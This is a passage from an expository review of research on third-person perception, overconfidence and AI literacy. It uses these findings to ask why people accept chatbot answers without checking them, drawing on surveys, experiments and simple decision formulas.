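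The evidence for first-person perception is weaker than that for third-person perception. The estimate for desirable advertisements combines only seven results, compared with 27 for undesirable ones. The result for public service announcements appeared after Moser and colleagues excluded some studies because of problems with their methods. Still, the direction of the difference clearly depends on what kind of influence a researcher asks about. This matters for chatbots because it is sensible to follow a correct answer but embarrassing to follow a false one.

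### Why people might see others as easier to influence

The most common explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. It is unflattering to be fooled by an advertisement but flattering to be moved by an appeal for charity, so people attribute the first to others and the second to themselves. This account predicts the reversal that Moser and colleagues found.

Another explanation is social distance. People expect others who resemble them to react as they do, and think strangers are easier to influence. In an experiment published in 1997, students who heard violent or misogynistic rap lyrics thought the lyrics would affect themselves least and young people in New York or Los Angeles most. But the students may have assumed that those young people listened to more rap, so the result could be due to social distance, expected exposure, or both.

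People seem to assume that the more of something others see or hear, the more it affects them, according to *Behind the third-person effect* (2001). For themselves, they use a more complicated theory in which the effect depends on conditions. This resembles the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character while overlooking their circumstances. A manager might call a colleague gullible for copying a wrong figure from a chatbot, but blame a deadline when she does the same.

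Memory may add to the difference. Mike Schmierbach, who edited the responses in *Another Point of View*, says he and a colleague found that the size of a person's self–other difference was related to how easily the person recalled examples of media influence. News about chatbots offers many such examples. Office life does too, since most employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, and a single story could give many coworkers an example of someone else's mistake.

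People also know little about how carefully others read. In the same collection, Myojung Chung argues that third-person perception traditionally depended on this ignorance, because television viewers and newspaper readers couldn't see how the rest of the audience reacted. Social media made those reactions visible. When reader comments under a news article show varied and balanced reactions, people see less difference between the article's influence on others and on themselves. Chatbot conversations are usually private, and mostly the failures become public, so a user rarely sees another person doubt an answer or look it up.

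If vanity causes the difference, telling people about others' habits should not shrink it much. Chung's evidence about comments suggests that missing information is at least part of the cause, but those comments were about news articles, and the finding may not apply to chatbots.

### From perception to action

Most research on the behavioral claim concerns censorship. People with a larger self–other difference are more willing to censor pornography, violent television, and advertisements for cigarettes, alcohol and gambling. Studies found no such link for coverage of a famous murder trial or for an advertisement denying the Holocaust.

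The link is also weak. In *Another Point of View*, Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun cite meta-analyses that put the correlation between the self–other difference and behavior at .11 to .15, depending on the behavior. Squared, these figures mean the difference accounts for only about 1% to 2% of the variation. They are more concerned that hardly any studies show that the difference *causes* the behavior. People who follow politics closely, for example, may both see a larger difference and be more likely to act against a misleading message.

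Even the small correlation may have nothing to do with comparing oneself with others. Suppose that support for censorship depends only on how much influence people think a program has on others, with a correlation of .20. If ratings for others and for self vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between support and the difference score is

.20 × √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The result is .14, within the published range, if the two ratings are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and .10 if their correlation is .50. In both cases, the difference score predicts support for censorship even though nobody's opinion of censorship depends on how they rate themselves.

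Researchers can avoid this mistake by using the two ratings as separate predictors:

support = a + b₁ × (influence on others) + b₂ × (influence on self)

A difference score forces b₂ to equal −b₁, but entering the two ratings separately does not. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* cites a reexamination of 14 studies using this method, which found that perceived influence on others almost always predicted support for censorship more robustly than perceived influence on self. If the comparison itself matters, the effect of one rating should depend on the other, so Schmierbach also recommends testing the interaction between them.

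General attitudes may matter more than either rating. In *Behind the third-person effect*, paternalism was the strongest predictor of support for censorship. Andsager suspects that many of the positive results came from the way researchers asked about behavior. Early surveys often asked respondents whether they would contact a politician to demand restrictions, and they could say yes without doing anything.

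Davison's behavioral claim was about what people do because they expect *others* to be influenced, such as banning a film or warning the public. Using third-person perception to explain why people rely on chatbots without checking their answers stretches that claim, because it assumes that users skip checks when they feel less vulnerable than others. Even strong evidence about censorship would not show that people skip checks for this reason.

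### How people compare their own chatbot use with other people's

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 people in the United States about ChatGPT. Respondents tended to think they would benefit more than others from its positive influence. This is first-person perception, which research on desirable messages predicts. They also thought they were better than others at using ChatGPT critically, ethically and efficiently.

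This difference in perceived ability depended on how much people felt they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. Someone who feels like an expert will therefore tend to see other users as less careful, whether or not the feeling is justified. Part of the link may come from the questionnaire, since people rated both their own knowledge and their own ability, and those who rate themselves generously on one will often do so on the other. Generous self-rating doesn't affect a measure of actual knowledge. But in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, felt knowledge was also a poor guide to how well people judged a chatbot's answers.

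Chung and colleagues also asked about government regulation and programs to teach people about AI. People who saw a larger difference in ability between themselves and others supported regulation less, the opposite of what research on censorship would suggest, but supported teaching programs more. Confident users may not want rules that restrict their own use, but may support lessons for others because those would barely affect them.

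People also describe their own use of ChatGPT differently from other people's. *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (2024) reports nine studies, seven of them preregistered, with 4,498 participants in total. Participants credited themselves with a larger contribution to work produced with ChatGPT than they credited others. They thought that they used it mainly for inspiration and that others used it to outsource work. As a result, they considered their own use more acceptable.

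Such labels could make reliance harder to notice. A student who asks ChatGPT for ideas and gets an argument with a false date may remember the exchange as inspiration, even if the date ends up in her essay. She also knows which suggestions she rejected and which sentences she rewrote, but she sees only her classmates' finished essays. However, the nine studies were about who deserves credit for the work, and a person can contribute most of an essay and still copy a false date.

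Research on human advisers bears more directly on whether people follow bad answers. *Perceived reliance on advice for others* (Majumder, Jung and Ziano, 2025) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,038 participants. In one, 577 Americans rated how much they, or the average American, would rely on advice from an expert or a non-expert. For non-expert advice, the mean rating was 2.77 for the average American and 2.21 for oneself, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. For expert advice, the means were 5.17 and 5.05, a difference that could be due to chance.

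Other samples gave similar results for poor advice. British participants thought the average Briton would rely slightly more than they would on a stranger's advice about health, legal and financial problems (0.20 standard deviations). Among 131 French-speaking students, the difference for novice advice was 0.44. These students also thought the average student would rely *less* than they would on an expert. Making a task harder didn't change the pattern, although the experiment's published summary and detailed results are inconsistent about whether participants saw any difference between themselves and others.

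Majumder and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs that others are more naive, less intelligent and more conformist. The evidence for naivety and intelligence is consistent, since participants in separate experiments expected a very naive or unintelligent person to rely more on a novice and less on an expert. The results for conformity conflict. In one study, participants who saw others as more conformist expected them to rely more on non-experts, but in another, participants expected a very conformist person to rely less on novices.

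None of the nine studies involved AI, and participants only imagined receiving advice, but the results suggest how people's opinions of chatbots could shape their opinions of other users. If the results carry over to chatbots, people who consider a chatbot an expert would expect others to rely on it about as much as they do, while people who consider it closer to a well-spoken stranger would expect others to trust it too much. People who express the most skepticism should then also see the largest difference between themselves and others. Third-person perception would be partly a result of doubting chatbots, and a study that found third-person perception among careless users would have to separate its influence from that of the doubt.

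### When people include themselves

People can believe that others are more easily misled than they are and still consider themselves vulnerable. In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) analyzed 726 questionnaires about misinformation produced with AI and found that respondents recognized it could easily influence them too.

People can admit to being easily misled and still show third-person perception. Ana, in the invented example, rates her own vulnerability at 5 out of 7 and other people's at 6. Her rating of 5 may matter more than the one-point difference in whether she checks. Fu and Li found that people who perceived stronger effects on themselves reported more corrective action against misinformation, as did people who perceived stronger effects on others. Neither perception was significantly related to support for restrictions or other restrictive action. These correlations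 don't establish that feeling vulnerable leads people to act, but they fit that idea better than a theory in which only other people's vulnerability matters.

People with more chatbot experience don't reliably show a larger difference either. An analysis of the 2024 Taiwan Internet Survey examined how 974 people perceived the risks of generative AI for themselves and for others, and found that their use of ChatGPT did not predict the size of the difference. This counts against the idea that regular users come to feel immune while worrying about beginners. But it doesn't show that there was no difference, and frequent use is not the same as feeling knowledgeable, which did matter in the US survey.

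People who feel capable may also feel less superior to others when a task is hard. Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, showed participants health messages written by AI or by people. Participants with more AI literacy, stronger critical thinking and more confidence in their ability to verify information saw a larger difference between others' vulnerability and their own. The difference was smaller among participants who found the messages mentally demanding. Chen and Chiu had predicted this, reasoning that people who struggle to judge a message realize they could be wrong too. Fear, anxiety and confusion were associated with a larger difference, and hope with a smaller one.

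Participants later received one of three short lessons, on how AI works, on fact-checking or on how messages manipulate emotions. The lessons reduced the self–other difference and made participants better at detecting false messages, and the lesson on emotions worked best. Literate people saw a larger difference, yet literacy lessons made it smaller. This may be because people who already consider themselves skilled compare themselves with an imagined beginner, while a lesson makes them notice errors they would have missed. If so, telling users they are knowledgeable about AI could have the opposite effect from showing them how they missed a convincing falsehood.

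### Misinformation and answers people ask for

Most of this research concerns messages that people come across, such as a false health claim on social media. *Does a perceptual gap lead to actions against digital misinformation?* cites a survey of 511 Chinese respondents who thought that false information about COVID-19 had a stronger negative influence on others than on themselves. Third-person perception should be strong for misinformation, because misinformation is undesirable by definition. *A Systematic Review of Third-Person Effect in the Context of Misinformation* (Zhao, 2025) covered 39 articles and found that the most studied consequence was support for policies, including restrictions and media literacy programs. We can infer little from such support about what people do with a chatbot's answers.

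People who ask a chatbot a question usually want the answer to influence them. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg, for example, wants to follow the answer. A survey that asks how much ChatGPT influences people therefore mixes being helped with being misled, which mass media researchers have learned to separate. The same person could believe that ChatGPT's good answers help them more than other people and that its false answers fool other people more than them. If the survey asks only one question about "influence", these beliefs could cancel out, and the person would seem to see no difference between themselves and others.

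Chung and colleagues' ratings of critical use come closest to measuring whether people check a chatbot's answers. But they compare how capable people think they are, and a capable person may not bother to check. A user could correctly believe that they are better than most people at spotting a chatbot's mistakes and still accept its answer about a train strike without looking at the railway's website.

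## Whether people judge their own vulnerability correctly

Some people are right to believe that others are easier to fool than they are. Third-person perception could explain careless chatbot use only if many people feel safer than they are and check less as a result. The usual measure compares people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of others. It can't establish either point, because it doesn't test how easily people are fooled or record what they check.

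### Earned confidence and overplacement

Suppose people estimate their percentile, meaning the share of the population they think they outperform at spotting false claims. A researcher who also tests them can split the advantage each person claims over the median into two parts:

claimed percentile − 50 = (actual percentile − 50) + (claimed percentile − actual percentile)

The first bracket is earned confidence, and the second is overplacement, which means ranking oneself higher than one's performance warrants. Someone who claims the 80th percentile but scores at the 60th claims a 30-point advantage over the median, of which 10 points are earned and 20 are overplacement. The people in this table are invented.

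| Respondent | Claimed percentile | Actual percentile | Claimed advantage | Earned | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 80 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Farid | 80 | 95 | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Grace | 80 | 30 | 30 | −20 | 50 |
| Hugo | 45 | 10 | −5 | −40 | 35 |

Ella, Farid and Grace would look the same in a study of third-person perception, even though Farid is too modest and Grace is badly mistaken. Hugo would seem humble because he says he is slightly below average, but he overrates himself more than Ella does.

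Some people are right to place themselves above average, but the average actual percentile across a whole population is about 50. If people claim the 65th percentile on average, they must be overplacing themselves by an average of about 15 points, though we can't tell from that figure which of them are wrong.

Lyons (2022), in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, used three nationally representative surveys with 10,004 respondents to compare Americans' beliefs about their susceptibility to false news with behavioral measures of it. In all three, people tended to think others were more susceptible than they were, a belief called third-person perception. But 62% to 68% of those who thought so were in fact less susceptible than average. People more involved in the subject tended to show more third-person perception, but not more overconfidence when their beliefs were compared with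 their performance. Lyons concluded that the traditional measure of third-person perception may often reflect real differences between people.

These percentages can make people's self-judgment look better than it is. If people's sense of superiority were unrelated to their ability, about half of those who felt superior would still beat the median. If "average" refers to the mean, the share could be above half by chance, since a minority of very gullible people would pull the mean down. The 62% to 68% also includes people like Ella, who are above average, as they believe, but misjudge by how much. The remaining third or so wrongly felt harder to fool than others, and a third-person explanation of careless use applies mainly to them.

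### Ranking oneself at spotting false news

Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues measured overplacement in two large US surveys around the 2018 midterm elections (*Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, 2021). Respondents rated the accuracy of 12 headlines, eight from mainstream outlets and four from false stories, laid out as they would appear on Facebook. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating of the false headlines from their average rating of the mainstream ones, so nobody could score well by believing everything or doubting everything. Respondents then ranked themselves against other Americans on a scale from 1 to 100.

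About 90% of respondents said they were above average, and three in four ranked themselves higher than their score warranted. On average, respondents ranked themselves 22 percentiles too high. Because that average includes people who ranked themselves too low, those who ranked themselves too high must have been off by about 30 percentiles on average. About 20% of respondents were 50 or more percentiles too high, according to the University of Utah, where Lyons works.

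Respondents in the bottom quarter placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile, and those in the top quarter at the 74th. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the worst performers overrate themselves most, supposedly because noticing their mistakes would take the same skill they lack. But a similar pattern would appear if everyone had equally poor insight. The bottom quarter's true average is about the 13th percentile. If every respondent had answered 69, the average self-ranking, the bottom quarter would have overrated themselves by about 56 points and the top quarter would have underrated themselves by about 19. The real gaps were about 50 and 14. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and cite work suggesting that differences in insight, a general tendency to overrate oneself and statistical artifacts all contribute.

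Self-rankings were almost unrelated to performance, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.10. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, only about 51% of the people who called themselves above average would have beaten the median. Lyons reported 62% to 68% a year later, so how much confidence counts as justified depends heavily on how researchers measure both the belief and the ability. The correlations are also weak partly because the test had only 12 headlines, too few to measure anyone's skill precisely.

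The study also included records of the websites that 2,547 respondents visited after the survey. In the first survey, 6.5% visited at least one site known for false news. People at the 95th percentile of overconfidence were about 6 percentage points more likely to do so than people at the 5th. The second survey, with far fewer browsing records, showed no significant relationship. Overconfident people were no more likely to visit mainstream news sites, so they weren't simply reading more news.

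Lyons and colleagues note that their correlational design can't show whether overconfidence causes the visits. People who regularly read false news may come to misjudge their ability to spot it. The overconfidence score also rises as a person's actual ability falls, and people who can't recognize false news would visit such sites more often whatever they thought of their ability. When the researchers entered ability and self-ranking separately, only ability significantly predicted visits. The estimate for self-ranking was about the same size but less precise, possibly because self-ranking was measured with two questions and ability with 12 headlines.

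Self-ranking was more clearly linked to what people said they would share. At the same level of ability, those who ranked themselves higher were more willing to like or share false headlines. However, they were no worse at favoring true headlines over false ones, and in one survey they were slightly better. In signal detection terms, they seem to have been more willing to share anything, rather than less sensitive to whether a headline was true.

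### Judging work done with a chatbot

People who use a chatbot have to judge the combined result of their own thinking and the chatbot's. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study from Aalto University in Finland, examined this. The researchers gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) available for each. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. Afterward they estimated how many problems they had solved, how many ChatGPT would solve on its own, and how many they would have solved without it.

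| Problems solved out of 20 | Participants' average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participants using ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| People without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (3,543 people in an earlier study) |

ChatGPT helped participants, who solved about 3.5 more problems than people in the earlier study who had no AI. But they overestimated their own score by about 3.5 problems and ChatGPT's by about 4. Their estimate of 17.7 for ChatGPT is probably somewhat inflated, because the answers vary too much for all of them to lie between 0 and 20. Even so, participants may have misjudged themselves largely because they misjudged the chatbot. Someone who copies every answer and thinks ChatGPT gets 17 out of 20 right will expect to score 17, even without overrating their own ability.

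A high opinion of ChatGPT can't explain how participants ranked themselves against each other, because they all had the same chatbot. On average, they placed their own performance at about the 69th percentile in the study, the same as the average self-ranking in the headline surveys. They had already ranked themselves at the 67th percentile before they saw any answers, so most of the overplacement was there from the start.

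Overestimating one's score is a separate error from overplacing oneself, which means ranking oneself too high relative to others. If everyone in a group scored 13 but thinks that they and all the others scored 17, they all overestimate their scores, but nobody overplaces themselves. Overplacement is more relevant to third-person perception.

Participants had only a weak sense of which answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. It distinguished right from wrong answers with a discrimination score of 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. This is close to the 0.59 or 0.60 in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), an announcement from a Finnish research institute, reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question and often just pasted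 the question in. This could inflate confidence because, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), quick, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor their own work.

In a second study with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for judging their performance accurately and added a group without AI. The results followed the same pattern, so the overestimates in the first study weren't just careless guesses.

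Chatbot use doesn't always lead people to overestimate their results, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted their scores on a final test, and on average they guessed too low. The group without AI underestimated by 0.93 questions and the group with AI alone by 0.53, but the differences among the experiment's five groups could be due to chance. These participants were predicting a test score, while the Aalto participants were judging work they had already done with ChatGPT. The tests may also have differed in difficulty.

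### How much people think they use AI

People might also underestimate their exposure to a chatbot's errors because they don't realize how often they use one. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies, with 2,691 participants in total, on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding the misspelled word in a sentence or writing a thank-you message. In the first study, some participants said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, while others did the tasks and could use GPT-4o if they wished.

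The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, but the people doing the tasks used it for 47%. For the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. In one set of five tasks, about 2% of people said they would use AI, but 21% to 54% of the people doing each task used it.

These numbers come from different groups, so they don't show that any individual misjudged their own use. The researchers used separate groups because people who had just stated a preference might have tried to stick to it. The question was also about preference, and a person can prefer to do arithmetic alone but still use a chat window that is already open on the page. Use didn't always mean reliance either, since the researchers counted anyone who sent even one message, including people who were only checking an answer they already had.

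In the second study, people predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task. It saved them 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks it slowed them down by 10 seconds. They predicted the time they would need alone quite accurately but thought that working with AI would take about half as long as it did. They also predicted that AI would reduce their mental effort by 0.90 points on a 7-point scale, but it reduced it by 0.62. This error came mainly from overestimating how much effort the tasks would take alone.

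Brief experience didn't correct these beliefs. In the third study, people who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who did the first two alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although the remaining tasks were all easy. Yu and colleagues measured this within a single session, so the effect may partly be inertia.

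None of the three studies asked participants to compare themselves with other users or tested whether they accepted wrong answers. If people do underestimate their own use in daily life, they could sincerely believe that other people overuse chatbots and they don't. They could make this mistake even if they judged accurately how easily a chatbot could mislead them.

### AI literacy and confidence

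In the Aalto study, participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, so technical knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The AI literacy questionnaire's other two scales, critical appraisal and practical use, had no clear relationship with overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", a stronger claim than a small correlation on one of three scales can support.

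Participants also rated their own literacy, so a tendency to rate oneself generously could by itself produce a correlation of 0.21. In the survey by Chung and colleagues, the factor that mattered was also how much people felt they knew.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured AI literacy with tests that have right and wrong answers. In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (have it write the assignment and submit the text as written). Students who got ten more questions right gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In another study of 401 online participants, those with lower test scores reported using AI more often over the previous six months.

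In four informal polls the researchers ran, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

Tully and colleagues found that less literate people are keener on AI, while the Aalto study found that more literate people are more overconfident. These findings can both be true because the studies measured different kinds of literacy and different outcomes. Tully and colleagues tested what people knew about AI and asked whether they wanted to use it. The Aalto researchers asked people how much they thought they knew, had them all use ChatGPT, and compared their estimated scores with their actual ones. A programmer could avoid chatbots for personal writing and still overrate the result when made to use one on logic problems. Someone who knows little about AI could use it for all their essays and still predict their grades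 fairly accurately. A person who feels knowledgeable but scores badly on a test of AI knowledge would belong to both the keener group and the more overconfident one.

The link between low AI literacy and enthusiasm for AI also depends on the task. In a study of 1,006 people, those with lower literacy were more enthusiastic about AI for tasks that seem to require human qualities such as emotion or humor, but less enthusiastic about it for other tasks. Tully and colleagues attribute the greater enthusiasm to a sense of magic, since a poem about falling in love is more astonishing to someone who doesn't know how a program could write one.

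People with lower AI literacy also thought AI was less capable and feared its effects more, yet they were more interested in using it. Doubts about what AI can do evidently don't always keep people from wanting to use it. But wanting to use AI doesn't mean accepting its answers unchecked. A student who had the chatbot write an assignment and then fact-checked it scored 4 on the students' scale, while one who took only ideas from it scored 2, whether or not they checked the ideas.

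### From feeling safe to checking less

Even if people overrate themselves, this leads to unchecked reliance only if it affects how they decide what to check. The earlier inequality for when checking pays assumed that people catch no errors without a check. Suppose instead that a person notices a share *s* of wrong answers just by reading them. A check then only helps with the errors they would have missed, so it pays if

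p · (1 − s) · d · L > c

where p is again the chance of an error, d the chance of catching it, L the loss and c the cost of checking. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, a two-minute check catches four errors in five, and a wrong answer would waste 100 minutes. For someone who notices 40% of errors unaided, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 2.4 minutes on average and is worth doing. If that person believes they notice 80%, they will expect it to save only 0.8 minutes and will skip it.

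Overconfidence can therefore, in principle, lead people to check less. But the inequality doesn't include other people's gullibility, so believing that everyone else falls for a chatbot's mistakes doesn't by itself give someone less reason to check. That belief can matter only indirectly, if it makes people overestimate how many errors they would notice themselves.

Corbu, Halagiera and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory superiority about misinformation detection and its relationship to knowledge*, surveyed 26,000 people in 18 democracies about false news. In every country, people overestimated their ability to detect misinformation compared with others. However, those who felt more superior reported *more* fact-checking. Nicoleta Corbu suggested a reason when she presented results from the project in 2023, according to a blog post by the media scholar Axel Bruns, *Perceptions of Other People's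 Ability to Detect Misinformation* (2023). People who often check facts may conclude that others are worse at it. Their sense of superiority would then result from checking and be partly justified.

In the same survey, more knowledgeable people felt more superior to others, which Corbu and colleagues interpret as a stronger bias. But when Lyons and colleagues compared self-rankings with performance in their headline surveys, people with more political knowledge were less overconfident. Although the two studies used different questions and countries, their results fit the idea that knowledgeable people feel superior partly because they are better at spotting false news.

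Respondents to the 18-country survey reported their own fact-checking, and the Reuters Institute's *How public checks information it thinks might be wrong* cautions that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check. So the survey is good evidence that people who feel superior don't see themselves as complacent, but weaker evidence of how often they check.

Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024), in *Fake News*, tested what happens when people learn how well they detect false news. They gave 2,413 Americans 20 news headlines, half of them false, and paid them for judging accurately. After ten headlines, a randomly chosen half of the participants learned how many they had judged correctly. Before and after the task, everyone divided a hypothetical $1,000 among consumer goods, health insurance and "misinformation insurance", a service such as fact-checking that would reduce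 the risk of harm from false information.

Participants who learned they had done worse than they thought lowered their opinion of their own ability and put more of the money toward misinformation insurance. This is the best evidence that feeling less vulnerable makes people take less care, because random assignment rules out the explanation that careful people just think differently about themselves. The result is compatible with the 18-country survey, since habitual checkers may feel superior because they check, and a person who gets a bad score may still want more protection than before.

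But the participants spent imaginary money on an imaginary product, which takes less effort than opening a second source to check each doubtful answer. They were told their own score, but not how it compared with other people's. A participant who got four headlines out of ten right could also have concluded that false news is hard for anybody to spot, and wanted protection for that reason. The experiment supports the idea that people protect themselves more when they feel personally at risk, but it doesn't show that comparing themselves with others has any effect.

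*Designing Against Deskilling* reports that people offloaded less work to an AI assistant when they got feedback about their own thinking. But the groups that got this feedback were not significantly better at predicting their test scores than the group that had only the AI. The feedback may have made people more willing to do the work themselves without making them better judges of their own ability.

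### Self-belief and reliance in the same people

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured both people's confidence in themselves and their use of AI advice. The researchers asked 200 Americans to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office retreat. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information. They could then request advice, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4 and edited to remove a key step.

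People were more likely to request advice if they had *less* confidence in themselves or more confidence in the AI. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but didn't check it thoroughly and missed important information. In a second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people saw advice, and seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Shaw and Nave also found that people with a chatbot felt more confident than those working alone. Researchers who measure self-confidence only after people have used a chatbot may therefore find that confident users rely on it more, even if being confident beforehand made people less likely to use it.

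People who felt capable relied on AI less, which is weaker evidence against the third-person explanation than it appears. Colombatto and colleagues asked about confidence in planning a camping trip, but the explanation depends on confidence in spotting a chatbot's mistakes. A good planner has less need for advice, while someone who feels sure of catching errors may accept advice more freely. The researchers also didn't ask participants to compare themselves with other people.

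Comparing oneself with others may matter less for chatbots than for mass media. Chen and Chiu argue that people can regard AI as technically superior and still not trust its health advice, which complicates the sense of superiority behind third-person perception. When people decide whether to accept an answer, in practice they compare their own judgment with the chatbot's.

None of these studies reports whether people who think other users are easier to mislead check a chatbot's answers less. To test this directly, researchers would ask people, before they start, how many of a chatbot's errors they expect to notice and how many they expect other users to notice, then record what they check when an answer is wrong. Researchers would also need to measure how many errors each person notices unaided, since someone who skips a check because they are good at spotting mistakes is not being careless.

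The Aalto study collected some of the data such a test would need. Participants ranked themselves against the others before starting, and the researchers recorded their chats and final answers and made the study's data public. Fernandes and colleagues based their analysis on estimated scores instead of these rankings. Someone could use the data to check whether the people who ranked themselves highest were more likely to submit ChatGPT's wrong answers. This wouldn't test whether a sense of superiority keeps people from looking for a second source, because everyone had to consult ChatGPT on every problem.

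## Other explanations for relying on a source one doubts

People might follow answers from a chatbot they doubt for reasons unrelated to how they compare themselves with other users. Most of the proposed reasons could explain why someone read a wrong answer and used it, so collecting more such cases can't show which reason is right. A useful test needs a situation in which only one explanation predicts a change in behavior.

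### Relying because it usually pays

The inequality for when checking is worthwhile implies that a user can doubt a chatbot and still sensibly skip most checks. If that is why people skip them, they should check more when an error would do more harm or when a check gets quicker. More exactly, their checking should depend only on the ratio of the loss from an error to the effort of a check. Suppose 30% of users check an answer when an error would waste 50 minutes and a check takes two. About 30% should also check when an error would waste 25 minutes and a check takes one. The other explanations give no reason to expect the two figures to match.

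Existing experiments bear on this only loosely. In a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links to sources, which make checking quicker, lowered agreement with a fictional chatbot's wrong answers, although most participants never opened one. Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI system and found that explanations can reduce overreliance. With chatbots, explanations have tended to increase it. Presumably people can quickly check an explanation of a maze route by tracing the route, but have no similar way to check an explanation of a historical date.

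As for stakes, Shaw and Nave's bonus for right answers came together with feedback, so its own effect is unknown.

This explanation does not easily fit the lawyers who filed fake citations. Suppose that looking up a case takes 5 minutes and that a sanction means 1,000 hours of lost work for the lawyer. Looking up the case is worth the time if the chance that the citation leads to a sanction is above 1 in 12,000. Even if courts caught only one fake citation in ten, a lawyer could justify skipping the check only by believing that fewer than 1 in 1,200 of ChatGPT's citations were fake. Matthew Reeves, whose firm had warned him about fabrications, had no good reason to believe the rate was that low.

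Other users may rely on the output because of how the tool was sold to them. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company promoting its AI tool as reliable or already vetted invites users to treat the output as checked. A customer who believes the advertising and skips the check is reasoning soundly from a false premise, so accurate information about error rates should change what they do.

### General doubts and particular answers

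By the late 1970s, some social psychologists had become pessimistic about using attitudes to predict behavior. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the research in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, describing both attitudes and acts by their target, action, context and time. They found that attitudes predicted behavior strongly only when at least the target and the action matched. A typical poll about chatbots does not meet this condition, known as the correspondence principle.

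| Element | The opinion "chatbots make mistakes" | The act of checking one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Chatbots in general | This answer about a registration deadline |
| Action | None | Opening the county's website |
| Context | None | At a bus stop, on a phone |
| Time | None | Tuesday morning |

A person can also believe that chatbots make mistakes and still accept every answer without contradicting herself. If 5% of answers are wrong and errors occur independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 answers is wrong, even though each answer has a 95% chance of being right.

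If mismatched questions explain the gap between doubt and behavior, it should shrink when researchers ask about the particular answer or about the act of checking it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, ratings of how difficult a question was for the chatbot strongly predicted disagreement with its answer but only modestly predicted a visit to an ordinary website. The correspondence principle suggests a reason. A difficulty rating concerns the right target but not the act of checking, and someone who doubts an answer can still dislike looking things up.

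Spearing and colleagues' inoculation mainly changed opinions of AI, while first-person hedges on particular answers mainly changed behavior, which also fits the principle. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) also found no evidence of a link between trust and judgments of truth.

General attitudes are not useless, though. They may predict a pattern of behavior better than a single act, because the accidents of each occasion average out. Suppose doubt about chatbots has a correlation of r with checking any one answer, and checks of different answers have a correlation of ρ with one another. The correlation between doubt and the number of checks over n answers is then

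r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With r = .15, ρ = .20 and 20 answers, the correlation is .31, about twice that for one answer. But if people are very consistent, as most of Yazan and colleagues' participants were, adding answers raises the correlation only slightly. With ρ = .80, it is .17.

The correspondence principle explains why polls predict behavior poorly, but not why a person leaves a particular answer unchecked, so it is compatible with any of the other explanations.

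### Accepting by default

People may not think of their doubts while they are reading. According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed from research on lying, people passively believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Levine's *When to believe lies* describes hundreds of experiments in which people tried to tell honest statements from lies. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They also believed statements more often than they doubted them, even after a warning that some might be lies.

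Those participants knew what they were looking for, but Clare and Levine (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, found that people seldom assess whether someone is telling the truth when nothing prompts them to. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect it, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is near zero, compared with 54% when people know to look for lies.

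Levine argues that asking people about honesty can itself trigger suspicion. A pollster's question about chatbots could likewise raise a doubt that would not have occurred to the respondent while planning a trip. The gap between what people say and what they do would then arise because the poll prompts them to consider accuracy and ordinary use does not. This fits the survey by Ryser and colleagues, in which only 3% of participants gave any explicit reason for not checking.

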